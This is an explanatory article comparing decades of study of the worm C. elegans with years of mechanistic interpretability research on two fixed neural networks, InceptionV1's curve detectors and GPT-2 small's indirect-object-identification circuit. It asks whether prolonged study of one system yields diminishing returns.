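# Diminishing returns from prolonged study of a single fixed neural network or organism

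## What it means to study one fixed system for years

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between them in 1986, and biologists have corrected and extended it since, but they can still explain only part of what the worm does. They know which neurons make it back away from a touch on the head, for instance, but *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behavior as unresolved.

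A fixed target is a system that stays more or less the same while researchers study it, such as the worm or a trained neural network whose internal numbers no longer change. For any fixed target, one can ask how much the tenth year of study adds to the first nine, and whether further effort eventually yields very little. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that AI as a whole is further ahead than the effort to understand its inner workings. One argument for pausing AI development is that a pause would let that effort catch up. This argument depends on the assumption that researchers would keep learning from the same models if they had several more years to study them.

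### Trained networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights. It consists of layers of simple units, called neurons after the cells in the brain. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by weights and adds up the results. In many networks, it passes the sum on only if the sum is positive. One neuron therefore excites another if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the outputs are good. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, works this way to turn pixels into the names of objects.

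Language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, also have attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. At each word, a head divides its attention among the earlier words and adds a transformed version of what it finds there to the model's running record for the current word. For example, when the text is "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", a few heads carry the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

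Once training stops, a neural network's weights no longer change, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, run the network on a million inputs and record what every neuron did each time. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a neural network researcher, lists the practical advantages. The recordings have no noise, and someone who forgot to take a measurement can go back and take it from the same neurons. People at different institutions can also study what amounts to one shared brain. The essay says that its author and collaborators all know that neuron 447 in one middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the author once recognized by eye which neurons a colleague elsewhere had used in a picture on Twitter.

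Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior through the computations inside it. Having all the network's numbers does not by itself explain what the network does with them.

### Living organisms

Biologists who study the worm have far less information than researchers who study an artificial neural network, who can read the sign of every weight. The worm's connectome, a map of all the connections between its neurons, lists 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts) in the version that Sar and colleagues used. But experimenters have not yet established which of the chemical synapses excite and which inhibit, so modelers usually assume that 26 of the neurons inhibit their partners and that the others excite them.

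Neural activity is harder to record than wiring. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found no dataset that covers 90 percent of the worm's neurons at once. In one of the larger efforts they describe, Atanas and colleagues imaged about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each and recorded roughly 150 neurons, all in the head. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) makes up for the missing recordings by assuming that the neurons are independent of one another once the worm's behavior is given. There is some evidence for this assumption.

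There is also no standard worm to record, since even genetically identical animals differ in some of their synapses. A worm can also learn during a minute-long trial, so averages across trials are not enough to explain changes in behavior over seconds or minutes, according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*. A neuron's role can also depend on the animal's internal state. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes an example in crabs and lobsters, where some 30 neurons drive two stomach rhythms. Eve Marder and others showed that, in the presence of certain chemicals, a neuron that normally helps squeeze one part of the stomach can switch to the group that works the stomach's teeth, even though its place on the wiring diagram stays the same. Neurons can communicate outside the mapped connections by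 releasing chemicals, which biologists call extrasynaptic signaling, and ordinary connectomes do not include it.

*To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody had faithfully simulated the worm because the available data "was the limiting factor all along." If work on a frozen network slows down, the reason can't be a lack of data, so it must be poor tools for making sense of the numbers, too few people, or a network with little left to find. In principle, this makes networks a cleaner test of diminishing returns than animals.

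### Terms for what researchers find

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to a curve at a different angle. The paper defines a feature more strictly as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest such combination.

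A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. In the curve circuit, simple curve detectors in an early layer excite a more refined detector in a later layer when their angles match, and inhibit it when their angles are opposed. Olah and colleagues treat features as the parts of a circuit, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses whole attention heads. Its circuit for supplying "Mary" in sentences like the one above contains 26 of them.

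In superposition, a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more features than it has neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This works because an *n*-dimensional space has room for only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place in a picture. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

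To undo this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The training rewards it for rebuilding the original activity from its features while using as few of them as possible for any one input. On the layer with the cat-and-car neuron, a successful sparse autoencoder would have separate units for cat faces and car fronts.

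Ablation means removing or overwriting one part of a system to see what changes. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie destroyed particular neurons in the worm with a laser, confirming his prediction about which ones control forward and backward movement. The obvious equivalent in a network is to set a part's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, probably because later parts of the model rely on the average value of their inputs. They therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that used unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who and leaves the rest.

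Faithfulness is how well a proposed circuit, run alone, reproduces the behavior of the whole model. If *F*(*M*) is the full model's score on a task and *F*(*C*) is its score when everything outside the circuit *C* is ablated, then a smaller gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| means a more faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues used the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one as the score. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so their circuit kept 87 percent of the performance.

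### Three senses of "fixed"

A neural network with frozen weights, a single animal and a laboratory species can each be regarded as a fixed system, but in quite different senses.

A frozen set of weights is strictly fixed. Two researchers who load the same file ten years apart and feed it the same input will see the same activity, apart from rounding error. If they edit the weights, they create a second network and still have the original.

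An individual animal remains the same animal, but it learns and ages, and a worm dies within weeks. Mapping an animal's synapses also requires killing it, preserving the tissue chemically and cutting it into sections some tens of nanometers thick, so nobody can record from the mapped neurons afterward. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that datasets matching wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. White and colleagues pieced the 1986 map together from five worms (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male).

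When biologists say they have studied "the worm" for decades, they mean a species, or a standard laboratory strain of it. *C. elegans* is a model organism, a species that many people study intensively as a stand-in for others. AI researchers have borrowed the phrase for models that they deliberately train to misbehave. A strain is the least fixed of these targets because it includes the changes within each animal and the differences between animals, and because biologists can breed it and alter its genes. Since 1986, they have engineered strains that are easier to measure. One, NeuroPAL, has fluorescent labels that let an observer tell almost every neuron apart. Another, by Sharma and colleagues, has a light-responsive switch and an activity indicator in all its neurons, so an experimenter can set off one neuron and watch the others.

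A long run of discoveries about a strain is weak evidence that a truly fixed system can keep producing new findings, because people kept changing the strain. In AI, a design that researchers train repeatedly, with different data and altered parts, would be a closer parallel than a single saved network.

### Yield and exhaustion

A period of research may yield facts about the target, principles that also hold for other systems, or methods. For example, it is a fact only about InceptionV1 that neuron 447 detects cars, but it would be a principle that vision networks in general develop curve detectors. As an example of methods, Haspel and colleagues recall that sequencing the worm's genome laid the groundwork for sequencing the human genome, a benefit that had little to do with worms.

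People who disagree about whether a long study was worthwhile are often judging it by different kinds of results. At a debate at Columbia University on mapping larger brains, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said of the map of the worm's neural connections that "that connectome by itself has not explained anything." Cornelia Bargmann, who had by then worked on the worm for more than two decades, told Scientific American that the map had helped her field learn much of what it knows about the animal's rapid behaviors, and that researchers start from it whenever they plan an experiment. Movshon had already granted that many elegant experiments rested on the map, but he wanted a finished account of how the nervous system produces behavior, while Bargmann was crediting the map with the hypotheses it had made possible. Oliver Hobert, another longtime worm researcher, claimed that the work had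 produced principles common to much of biology.

Studying one system can reveal general principles only if findings or methods from it transfer to other systems. Olah and colleagues suspected that they often do, because they had seen curve detectors in four vision networks of different design, though they called their evidence anecdotal. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) compares such recurrences to convergent evolution, in which bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately, but also reports that some of the largest vision networks split a familiar feature into several more specific ones. Olah and colleagues reasoned that if transfer mostly fails, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year."

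A discovery curve plots the running total of findings about a target over the years. If the curve levels off, there may be little left to find. Or researchers may have found all that their method can detect, and will need a different tool to find the rest. They may also have left for newer systems, in which case the leveling is not evidence about the target.

Zanichelli and colleagues judge that mapping the wiring of more individual worms may add little, because the wiring is so similar from one worm to the next. But their survey of what nobody has recorded shows that there is still more to learn from the worm. Progress also depends on how many people do the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's workings in a computer, and in so small a field a few departures could slow progress.

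Departures are the easiest of these causes to detect. A curve of findings that leveled off only because people left will keep rising if plotted against hours of research instead of years. It is harder to tell whether the method or the target is exhausted. The direct test is to apply a new method to the same target. New findings would show that the target was not exhausted, but if none appear, a still newer method might succeed, so a claim that a target is exhausted needs a separate measure of how much remains unexplained. Faithfulness is the obvious candidate for networks, but it covers one task at a time and can miss working parts. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally carry the name to the end of the sentence, performance fell by only 5 percent because other heads they had not yet identified took over.

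## InceptionV1, an image classifier reopened with new tools

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them dog breeds. By 2020 it was six years old and newer classifiers had long overtaken it, but a small group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, chose to study it in detail. They planned to work out what each of its roughly 10,000 neurons responds to, one at a time, and then explain the connections between them. In March of that year, the online journal Distill began publishing their Circuits thread, a series of short articles on the project.

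Researchers had to understand the neurons before the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk at a computer vision conference, Olah (2020) pointed out that nobody can interpret a weight without knowing what the neurons at both ends of it do. He also challenged the field to understand one network completely, however much effort it took, and named InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate because researchers had already studied it so much.

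### The first five layers

The team started with the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons, and sorted them into families. Most neurons in the first layer detect edges or color contrasts. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer respond to lines, and a few respond to tiny curves. The fifth layer, which researchers call mixed3b, has neurons that detect circles, spirals, parting fur and the boundaries between objects, as well as crude detectors for very small heads.

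The researchers regarded many of these families as categories of convenience. They had spent months on some neurons and a few minutes on others. Olah estimated that they had explained about 80 percent of the neurons in the early layers, which leaves about 200 unexplained. Many of the unexplained neurons in mixed3b seemed to be halfway to detecting parts of animals but also responded to many other things. For the whole network, he estimated that the team understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well." These figures rest on the researchers' own judgment of whether they understood a neuron, a looser standard than the one they applied to curves.

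### Testing the curve detectors

Ten neurons in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. The team chose to study them because many researchers doubted that neurons detect anything a person could name. Nearly everyone accepted that networks detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family, but it took months.

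In one test, a program adjusted the pixels of an image to raise a single neuron's response as far as possible. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the program also rewarded variety among the images. Every mark in these images is there because it increased the response, so the neuron can't be reacting to something else that tends to appear with curves in photographs.

The results were less clear for real photographs. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how neuron 379 had responded to them. The pictures that activated it strongly contained curves at the right angle. But the neuron responds in only about 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to pictures in which Cammarata had found no curve. When responses were weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55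 percent of the total. The team attributed part of the remainder to labeling errors. After hundreds of pictures, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer reliably judge faint curves. When the researchers traced which parts of a picture had activated the neuron, they often found a subtle curve he had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the neuron's responses to correct labels that were meant to test the neuron independently.

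Drawn curves avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the angle and the radius. The team rendered curves at many orientations and radii and plotted each neuron's response to each one. The most effective drawings raised the neurons' responses as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs, and color made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the angles off. The plots also showed that the detectors are fragile, since barely perceptible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

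To see the whole family at once, the researchers plotted each neuron's responses as a petal, with orientation running around a circle and strength of response as distance from the center. As a curve turns, one neuron's response fades and its neighbor's rises. The petals cover most of the circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers partly attributed the gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles.

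### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. The connection from an early curve detector to a later one is therefore a five by five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two neurons detect the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around them, so the later neuron responds most when short pieces of curve line up along a larger arc. Olah and colleagues found that this pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation. They also found that line detectors contribute, and that there are many smaller weights whose role they could not explain.

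If this reading is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors without training. Olah and Cammarata did so with a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-built neurons with the originals on drawn curves and found that their responses roughly matched across a range of radii and orientations.

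This is a demanding test, because a serious gap in the explanation would probably have produced detectors that did not work. But it shows only that the method described is enough to detect drawn curves. The original neurons might still do something more with those small weights. The test also covers only ten neurons, a thousandth of the network.

### Why the work on single neurons stalled

The curve detectors were a favorable case because each has one main meaning. Many other neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the team could not read a circuit from the weights between neurons like that. One of the open questions Olah listed in 2020 was whether superposition also produces "hidden features" that nobody ever sees because each is always a small part of many neurons. Studying neurons one by one for longer would not reveal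 such features. The last articles in the Circuits thread came out in April 2021.

### Sparse autoencoders on the same layers

Three years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) returned to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which had already worked on language models. Gorton first had to make sure that the network was the same. A library widely used for this kind of work had introduced small differences into one step of its copy of InceptionV1, which changed the model's behavior significantly even though the weights were frozen.

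Gorton trained the autoencoders on about five billion samples of the network's activity. One of the resulting features responds to brightness gradients. The neuron that contributes most to it is one the 2020 survey could not place in any family. The autoencoder divided that neuron's activity among brightness gradients at several angles, color contrasts and certain kinds of edge. Another neuron, which had seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side, turned out to combine a feature for boundaries in general with one for fur boundaries.

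Gorton repeated the 2020 curve tests, which used drawn stimuli. Some of the new features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded at orientations missing from the petal plot. A "double curve" neuron split mainly into three features: two single curves at different angles and a leftover double curve. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties for using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, as one would expect if the double curve had never been a real unit.

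One of the 2020 explanations for the gaps was therefore incomplete. The network represents curves at some of the missing angles through combinations of neurons, which the earlier method could not detect. Gorton described the paper as a very early report. It gives examples but does not measure how much of each layer the new features explain.

The survey's families also held up fairly well, although its compilers had wondered whether they were just a convenience. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a variant of the autoencoder to predict, from the network's response to an image, its responses to 32 rotated and mirrored versions of that image. Grouping the resulting features by similarity produced clusters that largely match the families proposed by hand and are more distinct than those from an ordinary autoencoder. The method counts rotated copies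 of a feature as similar, which guaranteed that it would group curves at different angles, but not that it would separate curves from, say, fur or boundaries.

### One curve or many

The 2020 count of curve detectors in mixed3b was ten, and the autoencoders found more, but the number may depend on the size of the autoencoder. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on this layer, which has 480 neurons, and found that a meaningful fraction of the features were nearly identical to their closest neighbor. These features may be duplicates. Or the network may represent some property, such as the angle of a curve, along a continuous range, and the autoencoder may be dividing that range into ever thinner slices.

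The difference matters to anyone who counts features as discoveries. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million features used so many of them to represent a single continuous property that it found only 3 million distinct ones. They could not say whether real autoencoders behave this way. In their more realistic artificial examples, where a feature could vary in strength as well as in position along its range, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing it into more slices.

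There is now good evidence of a continuous range, at least for curves. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced the autoencoder's single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on and off together. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position within the block gave the angle. On this account, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features each capture part of the same structure.

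Because one block contained the whole range, Fel and colleagues could study how the network encodes the angle. They drew curves at every orientation and followed the block's output, which traced a closed loop, since a full turn brings a curve back to where it started. They broke the loop into components that go round once, twice, three times and so on for each full turn of the curve. The first three components account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance, or 89 percent together. Any closed loop can be broken up this way, so only the share that the first few components account for is informative, and the researchers checked that share against a random baseline.

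The second component takes the same value when a curve turns by 180 degrees. This would explain why, as the Circuits team noticed in 2020, the responses of some curve-detecting neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. According to Fel and colleagues, those neurons read from the second component. Cammarata, who hand-labeled the curve pictures for the original study, co-wrote the paper with them.

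The number of known curve detectors rose in 2024 and then fell to one in 2026, although understanding improved both times. Fel and colleagues returned to InceptionV1 for the 2026 work partly for convenience, since they already knew roughly what a new method should find there.

### Branches

From its fourth layer on, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches that process patches of different sizes, then joins their outputs. Voss, Goh and colleagues reported in *Branch Specialization* (2021) that neurons with related functions cluster in the same branch. For example, all 30 curve-related features in mixed3b are in the branch with five-by-five filters, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

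Gorton relied on this pattern to save computing time and trained the autoencoders for the fourth and fifth layers on one branch each, assuming that each feature would be in the branch that suited it best. Later experiments on the whole of mixed3b showed that features were spread across branches much more than he had assumed. Even the most specialized feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch, and many had far less. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so this heavily studied family was not representative of the rest of the layer. The curve results still hold, but autoencoders restricted to one branch must have missed other features.

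Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained autoencoders on entire later layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders allow exactly 32 features to be active at a time, which reduces the number of features that never activate. In mixed4a, the five-by-five branch specializes in complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, it has features for animals in particular poses or on a particular side of the picture. Mixed4c has some of these along with more general animal features, and by mixed4d and mixed4e many features respond to particular kinds of animal. Color features tend to appear in a one-by-one branch.

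Specialization here is a matter of degree. In mixed4d, the five-by-five branch supplies roughly 40 to 60 percent of most features for animal parts. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals both feed an animal-face detector, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had described a similar circuit, in which mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other over several layers and then merge. When the Circuits team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

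### How few people did this

According to Olah and colleagues, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, and Gabriel Goh and then Cammarata extended the work. Olah listed four teammates at OpenAI in 2020. The project's public chat channel had more than 300 members, but only about 20 were active, and about ten researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects. If five to ten people, many of them part-time, worked on InceptionV1 from 2018 to early 2021, they spent roughly 10 to 20 person-years on it. This is a guess, but the true total is unlikely to be ten times higher.

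The later work was smaller still. Gorton wrote both 2024 papers alone, and Bozoukov, at Miramar College, was the sole author of the 2025 study. InceptionV1 takes up a short appendix in the paper by Michaud and colleagues and one section of the 25-author paper by Fel and colleagues. All of this probably took no more than two or three person-years.

The second round of study therefore looks remarkably productive for the effort it took, but much of the work it depended on had already been done. Language model researchers had developed sparse autoencoders, and the Circuits team had produced the drawn curves, the petal plots and a set of families to compare against. A researcher applying the same autoencoders to an unstudied network would have had a harder time knowing whether the results were right.

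### What remains in the later layers

If the team understood 80 percent of the first 1,056 neurons and 3,000 overall, it understood about 2,150 of the nearly 9,000 neurons in the later layers, or a little under a quarter. Autoencoders have since made neurons a less useful unit to count, and nobody has produced an equivalent figure for features. Gorton has trained autoencoders on every layer and reports features that make sense even in the last one. Bozoukov gives examples from the middle of the network but no full taxonomy, so the later layers still have no survey comparable to the 2020 one.

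The circuits traced in InceptionV1 each cover three or four layers. No one has joined them into an account of how the network gets from edges and curves to a particular breed of dog, or hand-built a replacement for a circuit that detects anything as complicated as a dog's head. The studies since 2024 do not report faithfulness, so it isn't known how much of the network's classification their features would reproduce on their own.

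In monkeys, a later visual area called V4 combines the curvature of a boundary with its position on the object. Fel and colleagues predict that the same kind of block will reveal a similar code in deeper layers of InceptionV1.

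## One circuit in GPT-2 small, re-examined since 2022

The InceptionV1 team worked through its network layer by layer. Researchers studying GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, have instead kept returning to a single task, in which the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call it indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the task in 2022, and more than a dozen later papers have tested the circuit, corrected it or used it to try out new tools.

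GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. The right name's probability averaged only 49 percent, since many other words could come next.

### From the repeated name to the answer

To complete these sentences, it is enough to list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. They worked backward from the output with a technique they named path patching. For each head, they took its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, inserted it only on the direct route from that head to the part of the model they were studying, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

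Nine of the heads help detect that a name has appeared before. At the second "John", some attend directly to the first. Others, called induction heads, attend to the word just after the first "John", a word that earlier heads have marked with the name before it. Both routes add the position of the first "John" to the model's record for the second.

Four S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention later heads pay to "John". The signal includes both the name itself and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. Three Name Mover Heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. They seem to copy names in general. When the researchers simulated a Name Mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its top five output words more than 95 percent of the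 time, versus less than 20 percent for an average head.

Two heads, called Negative Name Mover Heads, also attend to "Mary", the correct answer, but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging reduces the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

The last eight are Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when someone ablates the three Name Movers. In the intact model, only four behave much like Name Movers. Two others copy both names equally, and two copy "John". The researchers suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to damage.

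### What the first paper left open

The circuit's faithfulness score was 87 percent, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Faithfulness alone therefore could not show whether a circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues added a second test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. In symbols, |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.

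The circuit passed when the researchers chose *K* at random or removed a whole class of heads, but failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original preference for the right name, and the sets that produced such gaps usually made no sense as groups. The paper reported the failure and left it for future work.

It also left out the MLPs, the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers. Removing every MLP except the first made the model unable to do the task, but the researchers did not investigate what these layers contribute. They also could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

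### Finding the circuit by program

Tracing the circuit by hand had taken a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program, ACDC, starts with the whole model and works backward from the output. At each connection, it replaces the information passing through with information from a sentence that uses different names. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

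On the John and Mary task, every head the program recovered was already among the 26. The program tended to miss the negative heads, because a search for parts that help with a task will discard parts that hurt. The program found them only when the researchers scored the whole range of predicted words and set the threshold very low.

This is reassuring about the heads that both searches found, but it is not independent confirmation. Arthur Conmy worked on both papers, and the program makes the same kind of substitution in the same kind of sentence, so it probably misses some of the same things as the original search. Conmy and colleagues warned against treating circuits found by hand as the truth. The published circuit has 1,041 connections, and they thought such circuits probably include some that do nothing and leave out others that matter more.

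### How much the 87 percent depends on the test

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated the connections instead, and the median faithfulness score rose well above 100 percent. A score above 100 percent means the circuit alone favored the right name by a larger margin than the full model did. Other reasonable combinations of methodological choices gave scores below zero, which means the circuit favored the wrong name.

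The score also depends on the order of averaging. The 87 percent comes from averaging the preference over all sentences and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's. Taking the ratio for each sentence first and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the replacement values, and they were higher when the repeated name came first.

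Scores for individual sentences varied widely around the average. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers one name over the other. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

They didn't claim that one way of ablating is right. Setting a head's output to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the components that supply that information. Replacing the output with an average keeps that information, so the circuit only has to account for the choice between the two names. The two tests therefore require different circuits, and a faithfulness score means little without a description of the test.

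### Sentences that should have defeated it

If the model drops repeated names, it should have trouble when both names repeat, for example when the words "Mary was happy" come between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink. When Wang and colleagues tried such sentences on the full model, it preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit on its own. They used one set of sentences in which "Mary" appears twice and another in which it appears three times.

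| Sentences | Full model's preference for the right name | Circuit's preference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model did worse on the altered sentences, as expected, but the circuit's performance barely dropped. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. The circuit keeps only the second "John"'s route through the repetition-detecting heads, because no other word's route matters much in the original sentences. In the altered sentences, the second "Mary" should activate the same heads, but the ablation removes its signal. The circuit therefore always suppresses "John" and answers correctly. The full model lacks this advantage, and one of its S-Inhibition Heads splits its attention between the second "John" and the second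 "Mary".

This exposed a flaw in the circuit as an explanation, since the circuit implied that the model would do better than it does. The researchers then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. These reused every head from the original and shared 92 and 85 percent of its connections, with additions mainly for the extra names. This showed that GPT-2 small handles the harder sentences with much the same parts.

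### Why other heads seem to take over

The backup heads revealed a general problem with ablation, the usual way to measure how much a part matters. If other parts make up for the loss, the measurement is too low. Researchers call this compensation self-repair and have since seen it in other models and tasks.

The negative heads partly explain why ablating the Name Movers reduces the model's overall preference for "Mary" less than expected. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that one of these heads lowers the score of whatever word the model is already about to predict, if that word appeared earlier in the text. In the John and Mary sentences, both negative heads depend on the Name Movers. When the researchers replaced the Name Movers' input to them with output from a sentence about other people, the negative heads attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John".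 Ablating the Name Movers therefore leaves less of a prediction to suppress, and the negative heads stop lowering the score of "Mary", which offsets part of the loss.

This gave the negative heads a function that makes sense outside one task, but it does not carry over unchanged to GPT-2 medium, the next model up. Merullo and colleagues (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that the equivalent head in that model lowers the score of "John", which helps the model answer correctly.

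Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. An ordinary ablation compares two states, with a signal and without it, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that was pushing against the signal all along. They instead varied the signal gradually. At a dose λ of 1 it has its normal value, at 0 it no longer favors either answer, and at −1 it favors the wrong one. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. They mostly found straight lines:

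*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Here *E* is a part's contribution to the right answer, *own* is what it contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A part with negative γ is a counterweight. Its contribution is smallest when the signal is at full strength and grows steadily as the signal weakens, so removing the signal altogether produces what looks like a repair.

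Most of the evidence comes from four larger models classifying statements as true or false, where 68 of 81 parts followed the law. In the GPT-2 small circuit, the law held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may need another explanation. If the account is right for the seven, they were never idle, and the name "backup head" fits their behavior in the experiment better than their role in the model.

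### The sentences the model gets wrong

Most of this work concerned how GPT-2 small succeeds. In May 2026, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a sparse autoencoder to study its failures. The model correctly completed 79.7 percent of the 300 sentences they generated. This test is stricter than the one behind the 99.3 percent figure because it scores the first word the model produces. A model that continues "gave the keys to" with "the" fails, even if it hasn't confused the two people.

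One of the autoencoder's 24,576 features, automatically labeled "cryptographic keys", was 56 times as active on failures as on successes. In 45 of the sentences, someone handed over "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these, but on only 7.5 percent of the rest. The word "keys" may have activated an irrelevant concept that interfered with the model's handling of the names.

The researchers then tested this explanation, and it failed. Removing the feature did not help, as accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. A simple classifier could predict failures just as well from the model's raw activity as from the 100 best features. When they repeated the study with five different random samples of sentences, this feature ranked first in only one, although the difficulty with "the keys" persisted in all five, with failure rates of 75 to 93 percent. The audit established that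 the object matters, which one could discover without looking inside the model, but it did not establish how the object affects the model.

Four months later, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found part of the answer. They went back to comparing only the two names, and by that standard GPT-2 small was wrong on 884 of 100,000 sentences. The 2022 circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the correct one whenever it failed to reproduce an error. Good scores could hide this gap because errors are so rare that a circuit could miss all of them and still agree with the model more than 99 percent of the time.

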